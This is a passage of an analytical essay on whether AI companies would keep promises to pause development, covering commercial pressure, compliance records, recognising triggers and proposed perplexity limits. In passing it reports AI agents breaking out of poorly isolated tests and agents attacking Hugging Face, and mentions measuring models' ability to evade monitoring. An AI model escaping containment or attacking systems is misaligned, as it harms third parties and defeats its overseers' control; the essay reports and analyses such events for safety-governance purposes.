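Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, and both sell it computing power. According to InterCapital, an investment firm, Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion to SpaceX through May 2029. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they cannot oppose a pause through shareholder elections.

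The contracts themselves matter more, because some require minimum payments no matter how little Anthropic sells. Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on others, force early repayment of debt and endanger its access to computing power, Mills reported. A board considering a very long halt would have to ask whether the company could keep paying, and a default might cut off safety research along with everything else. During a short halt, however, Anthropic could probably use some of the idle capacity to serve customers, since it has previously underestimated how much computing power it needs.

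Those customers can cut their spending quickly while Anthropic's bills stay the same, so a pause is most expensive when a rival keeps going. In September, Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. Mowshowitz found the same concern in the prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company understated to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, a long pause would surprise shareholders and be harder for executives to defend.

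### What the 2026 pauses left running

During the summer pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training but continued other work and kept selling their existing models. The pauses therefore delayed future products without immediately reducing income.

Halting sales would have been far more expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so two weeks without sales would have cost about $2.6 billion. Anthropic withdrew a model for two weeks in June because the US government forced it to.

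Both companies had a good safety reason to keep their products available. The agents had broken out of badly isolated tests, so the companies needed to fix their training and testing, and withdrawing a chatbot from ordinary customers would have done little to help. But a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same choice, so the choice of what to stop can't show which motive mattered more.

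Other decisions from the year separate the two motives better. Anthropic put most new features on hold for security work in the spring, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 around the time of its developer conference. A company protecting only its revenue would probably have done neither. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August, when, according to Nolan, it was also preparing for a listing. The timing does not show that the listing influenced the decision.

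So far, both companies have accepted weeks of delay for the sake of caution. Neither has kept a major model off the market long enough to learn how many customers would leave. Amodei's November pause could show this because it holds back the products themselves, but as of December 5 it had been public for less than a week.

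## What minor lapses predict about conduct at a pause trigger

No AI company has yet had to decide whether to accept a pause of many months, so outsiders tend to judge companies by the small promises they keep or break all the time. A simple model helps show when this is a reasonable way to predict how a company would respond to such a pause.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company keeps 60% of its cheap commitments, such as publishing a safety report on time. It keeps three for every two it breaks, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. (Odds are more convenient than percentages here, because doubling 60% would give an impossible 120%.)

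When the same company reaches a pause trigger, stronger internal checks multiply the odds that it keeps its promise, and stronger commercial pressure divides them. If its record on small promises gives starting odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, then checks that multiply the odds by 4 and pressure that halves them raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the checks only double the starting odds and the pressure divides them by 6, they fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33%. If the two forces grow equally, the company is as likely to keep its promise at a pause trigger as it is with its reports.

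We have assumed so far that the company always knows when it has reached a trigger. Suppose instead that it recognizes only 70% of the triggers it reaches, and that every miss counts as a broken promise.

| Checks multiply the odds by | Pressure divides the odds by | Keeps its promise when it recognizes the trigger | Keeps its promise overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 42% |
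| 2 | 6 | 33% | 23% |

Even in the best case, the company now does worse at a pause trigger than with small promises. It would have to recognize 80% of triggers to match its 60% record on those promises.

The example understates the chance that a company will stop, because a company can miss a trigger and still stop for another reason. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face breach, when it had not rated the models involved Critical. But the example also assumes that commercial pressure has no effect on whether the company recognizes a trigger, which makes stopping look more likely than it is.

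### A real record of promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

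OpenAI's score equals odds of 5 to 1. Under the worst assumptions in the table, its chance of keeping a promise at a recognized trigger would be about 63%, while the average company's would be 27%. A record on small promises can therefore overestimate how often companies will pause but still show which of them is more likely to. The comparison is reliable only if the stakes affect the companies about equally, and one company may be under far more commercial pressure than another.

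The scores also measure openness as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, although the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Companies have good security reasons not to describe these defenses in public, so the low score may reflect secrecy rather than weak protection. Weak protection would count against the hopeful hypothesis, because theft of a dangerous model could do great harm.

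The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Critics said this broke one of the same promises to the White House, according to Fortune (2025).

### Recognizing the trigger

Directors and executives may take part in a decision to release a dangerous model, and people may resign over it. But the finding that a model falls just short of a threshold usually comes from a few specialists discussing test results. No pause follows, and most employees never learn that there was anything to object to.

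Internal checks can grow stronger only once people know that the stakes are high. Commercial pressure can start earlier, because executives already know what a positive finding would cost. The specialists may therefore face heavy commercial pressure while their work still gets only the light scrutiny given to minor decisions.

The stricter the consequences of a trigger, the more reason a company has not to find that it has reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. According to GovAI, this perverse incentive was one of the justifications for rewriting the policy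 in February.

Honest specialists can also disagree. In February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. It had not treated any earlier model as High in this area. Critics said OpenAI had left out safeguards that the High rating required, which are supposed to catch a model working against its developer's intentions. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

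A company therefore has to recognize that a model has crossed a threshold and know what its own rules then require. Sometimes it must also decide whether a model is new enough to need testing. In the same month, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

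Outside evaluators can't always settle such questions, even with good access. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant. Nobody knows the recognition rate at any company, but 70% doesn't seem especially pessimistic for a threshold like automated research.

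### Inattention or erosion

Small lapses often happen simply because the person responsible for a report was busy or nobody senior had noticed the deadline. If this inattention largely disappears in serious cases, as the hopeful hypothesis assumes, a company's low-stakes record will make it look worse than it is.

Dario Amodei comes closest to defending this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but argues that its track record supports its strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In effect, he wants people to judge the company by these sacrifices, though he is not a neutral judge of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances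 sometimes leave it no choice.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky offers a different defense of broken promises. He explains that his goals for such policies did not depend on the commitments being "ironclad", because even an imperfect practice could influence later regulation if enough companies adopted it. On that view, changing a promise doesn't necessarily show carelessness or bad faith. But the same reasoning applies to a promise to pause, so it offers little reassurance that a company would pause when the trigger is met.

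The opposing argument is that small lapses weaken the tests, records and trust a company will need later. Rosie Campbell made a version of this argument in court. OpenAI's overdue framework review is probably the best example. The delay left the company's decision makers without a written Critical standard to apply to Astra, although it had seemed to harm nobody.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may be another example. In February, the argument was about the wording of a policy. In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models. Nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the attack.

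Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and they also seem to have let a routine mistake contribute to a serious one. Minor lapses can also damage trust. Casal and Bogui's survey of accountants suggests that an employee who has seen managers ignore a minor complaint has less reason to make a major one.

In the worked example, erosion would weaken both the checks and the company's ability to recognize a trigger. If past lapses meant that the checks multiplied the odds by 3 instead of 4 and the company recognized 60% of triggers instead of 70%, the best case would fall from 52.5% to about 42%.

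Gallagher, whose organization, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, makes a third argument. She contends that companies abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model, and that the pressure to do so grows with the commercial stakes. She cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". If she is right, the lapses are early results of the same pressure a company will face at a pause trigger, rather than accidents or the cause of later failures.

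The timing of lapses could help show whether carelessness or commercial pressure causes them. Careless companies should miss deadlines at quiet times as well as busy ones, while companies under commercial pressure should break promises mainly when keeping them would delay a product. Most of Gallagher's examples happened around launches, which supports her view. But people who monitor AI companies look hardest at launches, so they may miss careless lapses at other times.

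The kind of lapse probably predicts whether a developer will pause better than the number of lapses does. A late but honest report leaves the evidence intact, while a skipped test, a vague threshold or an unanswered complaint can make it harder to tell when the next trigger has been reached. A compliance score counts all of these equally, which hides the lapses that deserve the most attention.

### What so few cases can show

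Astra is the clearest case so far of a model that reached a formal pause trigger, and people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI kept its promise. Even if everyone agreed, one case would be weak evidence. Someone who thinks the best and worst cases in the table are equally likely to describe OpenAI should raise the probability of the best case from 50% to only 69% if the company recognizes a trigger and keeps its promise. Three such results in a row would raise it to 92%, if they were independent.

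The successes are also hard to see. If a safety researcher persuades a manager to drop a dangerous experiment, the company usually doesn't announce it. Outsiders can't name the models that OpenAI's safety committee delayed, for example. Leaving such decisions out of the public record makes internal checks look weaker than they are. But failures can stay hidden too, especially when a company misses a trigger and nothing goes wrong, so it is hard to know whether the record understates or overstates how well the checks work.

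Most of the 2026 training pauses followed incidents that were public or soon would be. On November 30, Amodei disclosed a delay that doesn't fit this pattern. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

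Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial. It is therefore some of the better evidence that a company will accept a setback without a scandal to force it. But the delay came after a summer of incidents that had changed what investors, staff and governments expected. Outsiders can't check whether the model would have been ready to train in November, and Amodei did not describe a trigger that required the delay. Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard, and then found that it did not yet meet that standard.

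### Triggers fixed in advance

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree in advance on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

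They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

An agreed numerical limit could make it easier to recognize when a pause trigger has been reached. Specialists could calculate a model's score and compare it with the limit, instead of judging whether the model could attack a well-protected network. An employee who objected to continuing could also cite the limit. If rivals kept to the same limit, a developer that paused would lose fewer customers, because they would have fewer better models to switch to.

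In the worst case in the table, suppose that a shared limit reduced the effect of commercial pressure from dividing the odds by 6 to dividing them by 2. The company would then keep its promise at 60% of the triggers it recognized. If it also recognized 95% of them, its overall rate would rise from 23% to 57%. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

OpenAI's proposal leaves out much of what would produce that improvement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments be precise and that outsiders be able to verify them. The proposal is fairly precise about what to measure, since it uses perplexity, but a company that doubts its rivals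 are complying still has a reason to keep going.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that pretraining had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,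 almost three years later.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the score by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Some changes would also be hard to classify as manipulation, since a company can have good reasons to alter how its model divides up text.

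The recognition problem would therefore remain. A few engineers would still make technical choices that hardly anyone else noticed, and those choices could determine whether the company had to stop. But an auditor can check a score more easily than a prediction about what a model might do. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, which could include reading the training code and data.

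Third, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another concern from the same post, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and might advance very quickly once the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues share this concern but think the extra time would still be worth having.

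Kaplan also wants companies to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the real dangers than loss is, but they require much of the judgment that a simple number avoids. METR's experience suggests that the research speedup would be especially hard to agree on.

Setting a numerical limit also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

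Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule that depends less on test results. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had earlier called for 60 (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Every new frontier model starts the wait, so nobody has to decide first whether the model is dangerous. Keeping such a short wait would be weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a long one. But Amodei writes that the company has begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised to admit. They should be able to see whether it waits the full 14 days each time.
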